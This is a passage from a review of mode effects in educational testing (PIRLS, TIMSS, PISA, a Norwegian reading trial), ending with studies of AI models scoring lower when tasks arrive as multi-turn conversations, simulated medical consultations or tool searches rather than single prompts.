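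Sampling error therefore does not explain the larger gaps, but their size depends heavily on which paper score is used for comparison. In the United Arab Emirates, the advantage on ePIRLS shrinks from 18 points to 8 when the paper score leaves out the stories, so more than half of it had to do with the type of text. In Chinese Taipei, leaving out the stories nearly doubles the deficit. The organizers make this adjustment possible by publishing separate scores for literary and informational reading, but the comparison still includes other differences, such as the topics or the share of written answers.

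Some of the country pattern probably comes from the screen. Chinese Taipei, Italy and Portugal did relatively badly on ePIRLS and also lost more than average in the 2021 bridge study. Norway did relatively well both times. These are only a few countries, and Italy's extra loss in 2021 was borderline, but the overlap is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Boys and girls mostly followed their country's pattern, according to Eivers and Delaney. In Ireland, girls scored about 5 points higher on ePIRLS than on paper informational reading, while boys scored about the same on both. Internationally, girls led by 16 points on paper informational reading and by 12 on ePIRLS. The smaller gap on ePIRLS does not show that websites helped boys, because the paper figure covers many more countries than the 14 that took ePIRLS.

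### Is online reading a separate ability?

The scaling removes the average difference, but it leaves another question open: are the children who read well on paper the same ones who read well online? If many children changed places, online reading would look like a separate ability. The 2016 data cannot settle this, because mode and task type changed together. The 2021 test added the missing comparison:

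| | Paper | Screen |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary texts | PIRLS 2016, bridge samples 2021 | digitalPIRLS 2021 |
| Simulated websites | none | ePIRLS tasks, 2016 and 2021 |

The cells in the top row differ only in mode, and those in the right-hand column differ only in the type of task. The 2016 comparison between PIRLS and ePIRLS is diagonal, so it changes both. The empty cell can't be filled because a printed page has no working links.

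Baghaei, Strietholt and colleagues made the right-hand comparison with the 2021 data in *Linear Vs. Nonlinear Reading*. They excluded the stories because the web tasks were all informational, which left 135 questions about ordinary texts and 91 about websites, all on screen. They fitted three models to the data from each of 25 countries and to the pooled data.

In the simplest model, one reading ability accounts for all the answers. The second has two abilities, one for ordinary texts and one for websites, which may correlate. The third, a *bifactor (S−1) model*, has a general reading ability *G* that matters for every question and an extra ability *N* that matters only for the web questions. The log-odds of a correct answer are then

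$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = aG + sN - d$$

where *a* and *s* give the weight of each ability for the question, and *d* reflects how hard it is. For questions about ordinary texts, *s* is zero. *N* is uncorrelated with *G*, so it represents whatever the web questions have in common beyond ordinary reading.

In the pooled data, the two abilities in the second model correlated at 0.87. By country, the correlation ranged from 0.79 in Chinese Taipei to 0.94 in the United Arab Emirates. In the bifactor model, general reading explained 90% of the common variance (the variation that the model attributes to shared abilities and not to single questions) in the pooled data, and from 79% to 95% in individual countries.

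The 90% figure understates how distinctive the web tasks are. It covers all the questions, including those about ordinary texts, which the model does not allow to depend on *N*. Web questions make up 40% of the total, so if all questions carry similar weight, the other 10% of the common variance is about a quarter of the common variance in the web questions. The correlation of 0.87 gives nearly the same figure, since its square is 0.76, which leaves 24% of the variance in online reading ability unrelated to ordinary reading. Online reading is therefore mostly ordinary reading, but the remaining quarter is enough to change the order of children with similar scores.

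#### How much the choice of model matters

Baghaei and colleagues compared the models using the AIC and the BIC, which both reward close fit and penalize extra parameters, though the BIC penalizes them more heavily. The bifactor model had the best AIC in every country and in the pooled data. It also had the best BIC except in Malta and in the pooled data, where the model with two correlated abilities did better.

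The conclusions for individual countries are less reliable than they look. Russia and Slovenia each tested just over 5,000 pupils on the same questions, yet Russia's AIC is about 78 times as large as Slovenia's. This is probably because the analysis counted each pupil once for every child that pupil represents in the national population. Counting this way exaggerates how much evidence a sample provides, so a small improvement in fit easily outweighs the penalty for a more complex model. Malta's pupil population is small, which may be why the BIC gave a different answer there.

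In any case, the two leading models are close relatives. If the abilities for websites and ordinary texts correlate at ρ, one can always write

$$\theta_{\text{web}} = \rho\,\theta_{\text{text}} + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;N$$

which for ρ = 0.87 gives 0.87 parts ordinary reading and 0.49 parts something else. The model with two abilities is thus a special case of the bifactor model, in which every web question draws on the two parts in the same proportion. The bifactor model lets the proportion vary from question to question.

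Baghaei and colleagues conclude from the better fit of the bifactor model that both kinds of reading have a common core, and that web reading also has some features of its own. They contrast this with a 2020 study of university students by Mahlow and colleagues, which compared reading single texts with reading several documents. A model with two abilities, correlated at 0.84, fitted best in that study, and Mahlow and colleagues concluded that the abilities were separate. But 0.84 and 0.87 are nearly the same, so the disagreement is mostly about how to describe the result.

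#### What changed between 2016 and 2021

The same group had earlier fitted these models to the 2016 data, when children read ordinary texts on paper and websites on screen. General reading ability was dominant again, but the extra online ability was more distinct. Its reliability (the share of variation in the estimates that reflects real differences between children) ranged from just under 0.4 to 0.58, compared with 0.16 to 0.29 in 2021, when everything was on screen.

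The drop probably arose partly because some of the "online ability" of 2016 was skill with a computer, which mattered for both kinds of task once both were on screen. But the amount each child did also changed. In 2016, every pupil did two web tasks as well as the paper test. In 2021, the only pupils who had both an ordinary informational text and a web task did one of each. Shorter tests are less reliable. By a standard formula, halving a test with a reliability of 0.5 lowers its reliability to 0.33, so the shorter 2021 test could account for a good part of the drop.

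With reliabilities this low, a separate score for a child's extra online ability would be mostly noise. An average over thousands of children is much less noisy, so the extra ability could still matter for comparisons between countries.

In the pooled 2021 data, an average pupil would have about a 62% chance of correctly answering a typical question about an ordinary text and a 55% chance for a typical web question. The web questions were harder on average in all 25 countries, though the difference was statistically significant in only six. This doesn't show that websites make reading harder, because the questions also differed.

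These results apply to web tasks in which the animated teacher points the children to the right pages. Baghaei and colleagues suspect that this guidance turns the tasks into more or less linear reading. Children who had to search for pages and judge their relevance themselves might show a more distinct ability.

### Do children who use computers more do better online?

The national coordinators of ePIRLS suspected that some countries did better online because their pupils were more used to computers at school. The Study Center found some support for this in the background questionnaires. In most countries that did relatively well on ePIRLS, about a third or more of pupils spent at least half an hour a day preparing reports on a computer. The share was 55% in Israel but only 21% in Sweden.

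Mirazchiyski and Gershteyn (2024), in *Technology factors related to the differences in paper and online reading scores*, looked for the same pattern among individual children in Denmark, Italy, Norway, Portugal, Slovenia and Sweden. (They write that the two tests had common questions, but Foy and Yin's item counts show that the tests had only the pupils in common.) They subtracted each child's paper informational score from the same child's ePIRLS score and tested whether computer use, confidence with computers, devices at home and school equipment predicted the difference.

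Children who used computers more did relatively better online in Italy and Portugal, as did confident children in Portugal and Slovenia. Devices at home also mattered in Italy. All these standardized effects were 0.10 or smaller, and some lost significance once the analysis included school characteristics. How often teachers used computers in reading lessons made no detectable difference in any country.

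Small effects are what one would expect here even if experience with computers matters, because the difference between two closely related scores is mostly noise. If both tests have a reliability *r* and the observed scores correlate at *q*, the reliability of the difference is

$$\frac{r-q}{1-q}$$

Mirazchiyski and Gershteyn give reliabilities of roughly 0.80 to 0.89 for the two tests. If both are 0.85 and the underlying abilities correlate at 0.87, as in the 2021 data, the observed correlation is about 0.74 and the reliability of the difference is about 0.42. More than half of the variation in the gaps between children's two scores would then be measurement error, which no background question could predict.

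The study also could not detect anything that affects a whole country equally. If all Danish schools give tests on computers and no Italian schools do, this could explain the gap between the two countries but not any difference between two Danish children. The study did find that the gaps follow a European Union index of countries' digital development: the Nordic countries rank high and did relatively well online, while Italy, Portugal and Slovenia rank lower and did relatively badly. But this comparison covers only six countries, and the Nordic ones differ from the others in many ways. Chinese Taipei, which has one of the world's leading computer industries, had the largest online deficit of all 14.

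### Later school results in Sweden

*Paper and Digital Reading Assessments* (Grammatikopoulou, 2026), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Gothenburg, includes a study of how well Swedish pupils' PIRLS and ePIRLS scores predict their later academic results. Both predicted those results meaningfully, with small but systematic differences in strength. The dissertation concludes that paper and digital scores are "similar but not interchangeable".

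That fits well with a correlation of 0.87. It also suggests that ePIRLS does not mostly measure skill with a mouse, because such a test would probably not predict school results years later nearly as well as a paper reading test does. The differences in predictive strength are harder to interpret. ePIRLS may capture some skill that matters at school, as Grammatikopoulou suggests, but a test can also predict better because it is more reliable.

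Good prediction does not rule out a mode effect, either. If every child scored 30 points lower on screen, their order would stay the same and the scores would predict later results just as well. Either test would then work for selecting pupils for extra help, as long as the cutoff came from the same test. But comparing screen scores with those from the last paper test would not show whether reading had declined. This example supports the measurement theorist Michael Kane's view that researchers validate a particular interpretation or use of a score, not the test itself. The dissertation follows Kane, according to Skolporten (2026), a Swedish education website.

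### Web tasks in PIRLS 2026

In PIRLS 2026, web tasks are part of the main reading test. *PIRLS 2026 Assessment Design*, by Yin and Foy, describes a now fully digital test with 18 blocks, each consisting of a text or web task with its questions. Nine blocks are literary and nine, including the web tasks, are informational. Each pupil does one block of each kind. Fourteen of the blocks come from the 2021 test. Because their questions stay on screen, they can link the new round to the last digital one without another change of mode.

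Sabatini, Kennedy and colleagues write in *PIRLS 2026 Reading Assessment Framework* that PIRLS is "not an assessment of digital or internet skills". By this definition, points lost through poor navigation are a mode effect. A web task has about three websites with 5 to 10 pages in total and about 1,000 words, compared with 500 to 800 for an ordinary text. The animated teacher still guides the children and helps those who can't find a page. This guidance should make children less likely to lose points through poor navigation, but, as Baghaei and colleagues suspected, it may also remove some of what makes online reading different.

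Putting both kinds of task on one scale is reasonable for an overall measure of reading because they correlate closely, but a country's score then depends slightly on the mix. Suppose that web tasks made up a sixth of the test in one round and a third in the next, and that pupils in Chinese Taipei still did 24 points worse on them than on ordinary texts. Their average would fall by about 4 points even if nobody read any worse. Baghaei and colleagues warn against treating the two kinds of question as interchangeable, even when both are on screen. The easiest way to follow this advice is to keep the share of web tasks the same in every round.

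## The same pupils on the same questions: experiments in other school tests

In a third design, every pupil works in both modes and the same questions appear in both, but no pupil has to answer a question twice. If a test has two halves, A and B, some pupils can do A on paper and B on screen while others do B on paper and A on screen. This gives answers to every question, and a score for every pupil, in both modes.

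Pupils who take the test in both modes may do better the second time because they have practised, or worse because they are tired. In a *counterbalanced design*, half the pupils therefore start on paper and half on screen.

### How counterbalancing works

Suppose testing on screen lowers every pupil's score by *m* points and practice adds *p* points to whichever test comes second. If tiredness outweighs practice, *p* is negative. Pupils who start on paper will score *m* − *p* points higher on paper than on screen, and pupils who start on screen will score *m* + *p* points higher on paper. The average of the two gaps is *m*, so the effect of test order cancels out. For example, if the gaps are 4 and 8 points, the screen lowers scores by 6 points and practice raises them by 2.

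This only works if practice helps equally in both directions. If a paper test adds $p_1$ points to a later screen test, and a screen test adds $p_2$ to a later paper test, the average gap is

$$\frac{(m-p_1)+(m+p_2)}{2} = m+\frac{p_2-p_1}{2}$$

With a true loss of 6 points, $p_1$ = 4 and $p_2$ = 1, the experiment would show a loss of only 4.5 points. Researchers can check for this by looking at the first session alone, before anyone has had practice. But that compares two separate groups, which is less precise.

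The gain in precision from testing the same pupils twice can be large. If scores have a standard deviation σ and correlate at *r* between the modes, the standard error of the average difference for *n* pupils is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-r)}{n}}$$

For two separate groups of *n* pupils each, the factor 1 − *r* disappears. With 800 pupils, a standard deviation of 100 and a correlation of 0.8, the standard error is 2.2 points for the same pupils and 5.0 for separate groups. Separate groups would need 4,000 pupils each to do as well. (These figures ignore the fact that pupils come in whole classes.)

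### TIMSS: a trial run before the change

The organisers of TIMSS ran a counterbalanced experiment in 25 countries in 2017, two years before the test went digital. Fishbein, Martin, Mullis and Foy (2018) analysed the answers of 16,894 fourth-graders and 9,164 eighth-graders. Each country picked about 800 pupils per grade, aiming for a mix of strong and weak schools rather than a random sample. Every pupil completed a full paper booklet and a full set of different questions on screen, on the same day or on consecutive days.

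The team first set aside 28 of the 187 fourth-grade questions and 25 of the 232 eighth-grade ones because their screen versions clearly weren't equivalent. Pupils had trouble entering fractions on some, and the system lost the drawings that others required. A few needed so much scrolling that up to half the pupils gave no answer, perhaps because they never saw the whole question. The results therefore apply to questions that had converted fairly well.

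Pupils still scored lower on screen in both subjects and both grades. The organisers had hoped to link the new test to the old one through shared questions, as usual, but after this result they added a paper bridge sample of 1,500 pupils in each country using the digital test. Von Davier, Foy and colleagues report the 2019 results from these samples in *Examining eTIMSS Country Differences Between eTIMSS Data and Bridge Data*. The table shows how much lower pupils scored on screen in both studies.

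| Grade and subject | 2017 experiment, percentage points | 2017 experiment, scale points | 2019 bridge, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth, mathematics | 3.6 | 14 | 2.7 |
| Fourth, science | 1.7 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Eighth, mathematics | 3.4 | 14 | 3.7 |
| Eighth, science | 1.5 | 7 | 2.1 |

Fourteen points is about a quarter of a year's progress in primary school and half a year's in middle school. A country's average usually has to change by only about 10 points between rounds for the change to be statistically significant.

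The 2019 figures cover only the 80 to 91% of old questions that the organisers classed as equivalent in the two modes. Pupils did worse on these questions too, so "equivalent" evidently doesn't mean equally hard. Von Davier and colleagues explain that the average difference needs a correction in each subject and grade before anyone can compare countries.

After that correction, 12 of the 94 country results still differed significantly from the average, when chance alone would produce about five. Fourth-graders in Georgia lost 8.3 percentage points in mathematics, three times the average. But a country's extra loss or gain doesn't necessarily carry over to other tests. Lithuania lost more than average in fourth-grade mathematics but less than average in eighth-grade science and in PIRLS 2021.

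Most of the remaining countries switched to digital testing in TIMSS 2023, but only Ireland, Azerbaijan, Bahrain and Flanders chose to run a national comparison with paper. None of the four found a significant overall difference in mathematics or science. In Azerbaijan, boys did significantly better in science on screen, and there were also more consistent differences between the modes in particular parts of the two subjects.

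These results are reassuring about the four countries' trends. But the comparison used scores on the TIMSS scale, which probably already include the 2019 correction. If so, the results show that the correction works for these four countries, but screens may still affect scores.

### When two versions are interchangeable

Fishbein and colleagues judged the two versions by criteria from the American Psychological Association's 1986 guidelines and later work on testing. Scores from two versions are comparable if both rank test takers in about the same order and produce about the same distribution, including the mean and the spread. If the versions measure the same construct, their scores should also relate in the same way to other measures, such as home background.

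TIMSS met all of these except the equal mean. Scores in the two modes correlated above 0.95 and had about the same spread. The loss on screen was much the same for boys and girls, and varied little with the number of books at home or confidence in using computers. Together these characteristics explained less than 2% of the variation in the loss.

A linear conversion like the one in PIRLS 2021 can correct a difference in mean or spread between two versions of a test, but it cannot change the order of the test takers or make a version correlate better with another measure. If the two versions rank people differently, the testers have to change the test or report two separate scores.

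The versions can meet the criteria without being interchangeable for every purpose. With a correlation of 0.95 and a standard deviation of 100, the differences between pupils' two scores would have a standard deviation of about 32 points, over twice the average mode effect in mathematics. Much of that spread may be measurement error. These differences matter little for a national average, but a lot for a pupil who needs a certain score.

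### Norway: strong readers lost the most

*Assessing children's reading comprehension on paper and screen* (Støle, Mangen and Schwippert, 2020) applied the counterbalanced design to reading. Norway was preparing to move its national reading test for ten-year-olds to computers, and in autumn 2015 it tried out two versions, each with five texts and about 35 questions. The 1,139 pupils in the final analysis took one version on paper and the other on a computer, a week apart, with 90 minutes for each. Teachers randomly chose which half of the class would start on paper.

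On a scale with a standard deviation of 10, pupils scored on average about 2 points lower on screen than on paper. Just over half did about equally well in both modes, while 373 did better on paper and 167 on screen. Stronger readers lost more than weak readers, the opposite of what Støle and colleagues had expected. The table groups pupils by their combined performance in the two modes.

| Readers | Paper | Screen | Loss on screen |
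|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest quarter | 39.5 | 38.2 | 1.2 |
| Middle half | 50.3 | 48.1 | 2.2 |
| Strongest quarter | 64.1 | 61.5 | 2.6 |

The published effect sizes are 0.31, 0.41 and 0.44 standard deviations, but they are based on the spread of scores within each group, which is much smaller than the spread among all pupils. Measured against the full standard deviation of 10, the losses are 0.12, 0.22 and 0.26. The mode effect is therefore smaller than the published figures, but the contrast between strong and weak readers is greater.

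Støle and colleagues suspect that screens interfere most with the more demanding kinds of comprehension, on which strong readers earn their extra points. Guessing could also be part of the explanation. The tests were mostly multiple choice, and a child who guesses both on paper and on screen should score about the same on each. The scaling model had no guessing floor to account for this.

The strongest girls lost 3.2 points and the strongest boys 1.9. The article emphasizes this difference, but 1.2 points in one of several subgroups could be partly chance.

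The overall loss of 2 points may be an underestimate, because the pupils left more questions unanswered towards the end of the computer test. The analysis treated a run of blanks at the end as questions not reached, not as wrong answers. This is reasonable for measuring comprehension without speed. But if the screen slowed the pupils down, they would lose marks for it on an ordinary timed test, and the 2 points leave out part of that loss.

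### PISA 2015 and the dispute over its correction

PISA is the OECD's test of reading, mathematics and science for 15-year-olds. In 2015, pupils in 58 countries took it on computers. A field trial the year before had randomly assigned pupils within schools to paper or screen versions of the same questions. Each pupil worked in only one mode, so the trial resembled the PIRLS bridge study more than the experiments above.

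The OECD's *The PISA 2015 Field Trial Mode-Effect Study* describes three models of the mode effect. In all of them, the log-odds of a correct answer on screen are

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=a\theta-d-\delta$$

where θ is ability, as before, *a* and *d* are the question's weight and its difficulty on paper, and δ is the effect of the screen. In the first model, δ is the same for every question and pupil. In the second, each question has its own δ. In the third, δ also depends on the pupil, because some pupils may be better at working on a computer.

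The first model fitted worst. The third fitted slightly better than the second, but their scores were almost identical (correlation 0.999), so the OECD chose the second, which was simpler. It then used item-based linking, with the questions that showed no detectable mode effect as the fixed points. PISA was better placed to do this than PIRLS because the difficulties of its reading questions on paper and on screen correlated at 0.95, compared with 0.88 in PIRLS.

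This method has two risks. A question with no detectable mode effect may still have a small one, and many small effects in the same direction add up. The correction also assumes that each question's δ is the same in every country.

John Jerrim of University College London examined field trial data from more than 3,000 pupils in Germany, Ireland and Sweden. Even on the questions the OECD treated as unaffected by the change of mode, pupils who took the science test on screen scored lower than those who took it on paper, by about 0.2 standard deviations in Germany, 0.1 in Ireland and only 0.03 in Sweden. *More doubts cast on reliability of Pisa scores* (2018), an article in the British education magazine Tes, reports his conclusion that the change might explain some surprising falls in national scores.

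Robitzsch, Lüdtke and colleagues (2020), in *Reanalysis of the German PISA Data*, estimated how the switch from paper to computer could have affected Germany's trend. Germany's official science score fell from 524 in 2012 to 509 in 2015. When they used the German field trial to link the two modes, the 15-point fall became a statistically non-significant rise of 4 to 7 points. Without that link, every scaling model they tried still showed a decline.

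Yuri Belfali of the OECD replied in Tes that the field trial was not designed to measure mode effects in individual countries. She said the samples were small and not representative, so nobody should use them to draw conclusions about national trends. This is a fair objection to replacing the official German result with a rise, since the German estimate for science came from 678 pupils and had a standard error of 0.08 standard deviations, or roughly 8 points on the PISA scale.

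But the same weakness affects the OECD's assumption that the mode effect was the same everywhere. The OECD tested 57 national samples and found few significant differences between paper and screen after its correction, but it counted a difference as significant only if it was more than three times its standard error. The remaining German loss in science, which Robitzsch and colleagues put at 0.17 with a standard error of 0.08, would not have qualified. The OECD acknowledges that the trial could have missed small and moderate effects.

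The OECD also argued that countries' paper and screen averages agreed at least as well as averages from two random halves of their schools. This is a lenient comparison because schools differ a lot from one another, whereas the paper and screen groups came from the same schools and should have agreed more closely anyway.

The OECD's correction probably made the scores more comparable, as Jerrim also found, but it left real doubt about changes in individual countries' scores. Andreas Schleicher, who runs PISA, said in 2017 that strong mathematics students in places such as Korea and Hong Kong might have found the computer test harder than equally strong students elsewhere. Representative bridge samples in each country, like those TIMSS used in 2019, could have shown whether he was right.

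### Can past studies predict a mode effect?

Past studies give a reasonable idea of the direction of the mode effect in reading. Sweiry cites three meta-analyses that put the average disadvantage of reading on screen at 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations, and the Norwegian loss of about 0.2 is close to these estimates. The size of the effect is harder to predict because it depends on conditions. The disadvantage tends to be largest when readers are short of time, have to scroll through long informational texts, and need to understand details.

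In mathematics, even the direction of the mode effect can vary from question to question. In one study that Sweiry describes, pupils had to add two circles to a grid to make a symmetrical pattern, and 64.5% succeeded on paper and 88.1% on screen. The pupils on screen could move the circles around until the pattern looked right, while those on paper had to picture the result first. By contrast, *Technology-based versus paper-pencil* (2026) found that mathematics questions were harder on a computer if pupils had to write a long answer or use GeoGebra, a program for geometry and algebra.

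Sweiry's framework can help test designers spot questions that might show a mode effect, but he doubts that they can reliably predict whether one will occur, let alone how large it will be. He points out that researchers still can't accurately predict how hard a question will be on paper. The evidence also comes mostly from low-stakes tests. *On-screen Assessment and Mode Effects* (Dodds, El Masri and Stratton, 2025), another review for Ofqual, found only four studies with data from high-stakes exams for pupils of about the age at which pupils in England take GCSEs and A levels.

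Mode effects may not fade as children get used to computers. One of the meta-analyses found that the disadvantage of screens grew between 2000 and 2017, while another found no significant difference between studies from before and after 2013. *Online testing and educational inequality* (2026) still found that moving tests online lowered scores by 0.05 to 0.25 standard deviations, depending on the statistical model. Poorer students lost more, unlike in TIMSS, where the losses were even. The study compared schools that switched at different times, which is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment.

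Sweiry concludes that testers who need to know the size of a mode effect have to run a study under the exact conditions of their own test. The TIMSS experiment shows that such a study can be accurate. Its estimates came within one percentage point of the bridge results two years later, even though the samples were not random and the organisers improved the software in between.

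## The same task given to an AI model as a question and as an interaction

These experiments are in some ways easier with AI models than with pupils. A model starting a fresh session has no memory of the last one, so it can do the same task in both modes without a practice effect. Researchers can also repeat each task many times. But it is hard to keep the task the same, because turning a question into an interaction usually means withholding some of the information, and often also changes the instructions, the answer format and the scoring rule.

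### One message or several

The cleanest of these experiments changes little except when the model receives the information. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) took 600 instructions from existing tests and split each into pieces. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out when he will have 60. In the split version, the user first asks only how long until Jay is ready, then adds about one fact per message. GPT-4o-mini played the user and chose which fact to reveal next.

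Fifteen models worked on six kinds of task, including Python code, database queries and school maths, with ten runs of every instruction in each condition. Every model scored lower on every kind of task when the instruction came in pieces, and the average loss was 39% of the one-message score. GPT-4.1's score fell from 91.7 to 70.7 in maths and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries.

Splitting an instruction also rewords it. To check whether the rewording lowered scores, Laban and colleagues gave the models all the pieces in a single message, as a bulleted list. The models kept 95.1% of their original score, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

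In another condition, the user restated every fact in one last message after the whole conversation, and the model tried again. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 90.9 with the bulleted list, 59.1 with the facts spread out, and 76.6 after the restatement. The list also gave every fact in one message, so the 14-point gap between it and the restatement probably comes from the earlier conversation. Models tended to answer too early, guess the missing details and then build on their own wrong answers.

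The scoring favoured the conversations, because a conversation counted as a success if any attempt was correct, while a model given everything in one message had only one attempt.

Laban and colleagues also split the loss into two parts. If *S* is the set of ten scores for one instruction, they define

$$\text{aptitude} = P_{90}(S), \qquad \text{unreliability} = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S)$$

where $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%, so they conclude that the models mainly became erratic. But the measure partly builds in this result. Four of the six tasks are pass or fail, which means that each run scores 0 or 100. A model that solves a problem in all ten runs has an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 0. If it then solves the problem in only five runs, its aptitude is still 100 and its unreliability is also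 100. What the figures do show is that the models could still solve most of the problems some of the time.

Whether the lower score is a mode effect depends on what the test is meant to measure. It is a mode effect if the test is meant to measure skill at maths, because the models receive all the facts in the end. If the test is meant to measure how well models help people who explain themselves bit by bit, the lower score is correct. The models had no warning that more information was coming, but this matters less in the second case because real users don't give a warning either.

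On average across the six tasks, the same four models led in both modes, but the ranking did not always hold on individual tasks. In writing calls to software tools, Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from third place to twelfth as its score fell from 97.8 to 36.3.

#### Newer models

In early 2026, Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward. The average loss shrank only from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, though some models lost 10 to 20% on Python tasks.

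Training can remove most of the loss. *Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that small models lost at least 31% when instructions came in pieces, and that training for this situation recovered 75 to 100% of the loss. The improvement carried over to other kinds of task with little further training. This suggests that the models could already solve the problems but mostly lacked a way to handle piecemeal instructions, which supports calling the loss a mode effect.

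Some models show almost no loss. *MIRAGE* (2026) tests whether assistants can still use earlier evidence as the state of a conversation changes. GPT-5 got 76 of 100 items right in all three states, while the losses of five open models ranged from 43% to 100%. These tasks differ from Laban's, but the spread shows that correcting every model by the same amount would be risky.

A fall in scores during a conversation is also not enough to show a mode effect. In *ToolTurns* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7% on opening requests and 68.6% on the second follow-up. But the follow-ups are different requests, and the judging model did not see the tool results from earlier requests. In 56.1% of its dialogues, GPT-OSS wrote its answer as plain text instead of calling the function that closes the task. This error lowers its score but shows little about how well it follows a conversation.

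### From an exam question to a patient

Medical exams are a good test case because the same patient can appear in a written question or a simulated consultation. An invented question, for example, describes a 45-year-old woman who has lost weight, feels hot and has palpitations. Her eyes bulge slightly, and blood tests show an overactive thyroid. The options are Graves' disease, a hormone-producing nodule, an inflamed thyroid and an anxiety disorder. The bulging eyes point to Graves' disease.

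In the consultation, the woman might begin by saying only that her heart races. The benchmark AgentClinic turns exam cases into such conversations. In the *Medmarks* (2026) version, one model plays the doctor, a second plays the patient and a third supplies test results. The doctor has up to 20 turns, then must write a set phrase followed by a diagnosis. Another model judges whether the diagnosis and the official answer are the same disease. If the doctor never asks about weight or checks the eyes, it could easily settle on anxiety.

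The written question did several jobs that the model now has to do itself:

- choose which symptoms and past illnesses to ask about;
- word its questions so that the simulated patient gives the relevant fact;
- request the right examinations and tests;
- keep track of the findings over many turns;
- decide when it knows enough to stop;
- name the disease without seeing any options;
- announce the answer in the required form.

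*Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (Long, Bao and Wei, 2026) compared the two versions for ten models on 1,000 cases, 200 from each of five sources. The simulated patient gave at most two facts per answer, and the doctor had 16 turns. On average, the models' diagnostic accuracy was about 20 percentage points lower when they had to collect the facts. The table shows the results for seven of the models on the exam cases from AgentClinic and on a set of rare diseases. "Facts found" is the share of facts that the model uncovered in the exam cases.

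| Model | Exam cases, full text | Exam cases, consultation | Facts found | Rare diseases, full text | Rare diseases, consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97.5% | 78.0% | 31.3% | 75.0% | 37.0% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 92.5% | 70.5% | 44.3% | 61.5% | 24.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.0% | 61.0% | 33.0% | 68.0% | 15.5% |
| GLM-4.6 | 86.0% | 72.0% | 36.6% | 59.0% | 21.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.5% | 54.0% | 41.7% | 32.0% | 10.5% |
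| Meditron3-8B | 68.0% | 20.5% | 28.7% | 25.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.0% | 57.5% | 47.8% | 23.0% | 9.0% |

The models had to produce their own diagnosis in both versions, so these losses don't include the effect of removing the answer options. The full drop from multiple choice to consultation would probably be larger.

Long and colleagues had to break each case into separate facts for the simulation, so they checked whether this made the cases harder to diagnose. A model given all the facts at once correctly diagnosed 94.5% of the exam cases, compared with 92.0% from the original text. This check serves the same purpose as Laban's bulleted list.

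But the instructions also differed. The full-text prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning before the diagnosis, while the basic consultation did not require it. Requiring the doctor to reason before each action raised GPT-5-mini's score on the exam cases from 61.0% to 67.0%, so about a fifth of its 31-point loss may be due to the prompt.

GPT-5 stayed first on the exam cases, but GPT-5-mini fell behind GLM-4.6. The 1.5-point gap between GLM-4.6 and DeepSeek-v3.2 is well within sampling error for 200 cases. The biggest change was near the bottom, between Llama-3.1-8B and Meditron3-8B, a version of the same model with extra medical training. The two score almost the same on the full text but are 37 points apart in consultation, where Meditron finds far fewer facts.

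#### Questioning and diagnosing are separate skills

Another experiment gives good reason to think the construct changed along with the mode. Long and colleagues split the doctor's job between two models, one to question the patient and one to organise the facts, make the diagnosis and ask for more information if the evidence was insufficient. With GPT-5-mini in both roles, the pair diagnosed 68.0% of the exam cases. When the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B asked the questions and GPT-5-mini diagnosed, the score rose to 76.5%. With the roles reversed, it was 54.0%. On the rare diseases, having Qwen instead of GPT-5-mini ask the questions raised GPT-5-mini's score from 32.0% to 46.5%.

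So the model that is worse at diagnosis is better at collecting facts. Points lost through poor questioning are a mode effect if the test is meant to measure medical reasoning, but they should count against the model if the test is meant to measure clinical skill, because doctors have to question patients.

The test designer and the model that plays the patient both shape a consultation, and the choice of that model affects the result. In the original experiments of *AgentClinic* (2024), GPT-4 as the doctor got 52% of cases right with GPT-4 as the patient, 48% with GPT-3.5 and 46% with Mixtral. Cutting the number of turns lowered accuracy from 52% to 25%. Scores on the written exam only weakly predicted scores in consultation. Those models are now outdated, and the later *AgentClinic* paper's comparison with people is too small to be informative, because it included only three physicians,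 who averaged 54% with a margin of 28.5 points either way.

Other researchers have found a change in the same direction. CRAFT-MD, an earlier method for turning written cases into conversations, supplied the skin-disease cases on which GPT-5 fell from 93.5% to 75.0% in Long's study. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* applied the method to neurosurgery board questions, and diagnostic accuracy again dropped in conversation. *MedEvoEval* (2026) ran 80 cases both ways with Qwen-Turbo and Kimi-K2.5 but treats the comparison as only descriptive, because the amount of information and the demands of interaction both differed between the two formats.

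Simulated patients may also be easier to deal with than real people. *ClinEnv* (2026) cites HELPMed, a study in which human participants played the patient and accuracy was much lower than when the models worked alone. Designers can also make simulated patients more difficult. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, which uses 1,273 exam questions, some patients favour a plausible but wrong explanation. A model that fails with such a patient may know the medicine but agree too readily, which is another thing to measure.

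### With and without tools

Tools can make a test harder or easier. *GSM-Agent* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) used them to make maths problems harder. It took the problems from GSM8K, the collection that supplied Laban's maths task, and hid each fact in a longer document. The model saw only the final question and had to find the facts with a search tool in a database of 32,315 documents. On a sample of 100 problems, GPT-5 solved 67%, about 33 percentage points less than when it had the documents in its prompt. DeepSeek-V3 solved 19%.

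The arithmetic was the same in both versions, so the difference comes from the search. GPT-5 made about ten searches per problem and DeepSeek-V3 made fewer than one, so DeepSeek-V3 often answered without searching. But when Zhu and colleagues told three other models to keep searching each time they tried to stop, accuracy rose only slightly.

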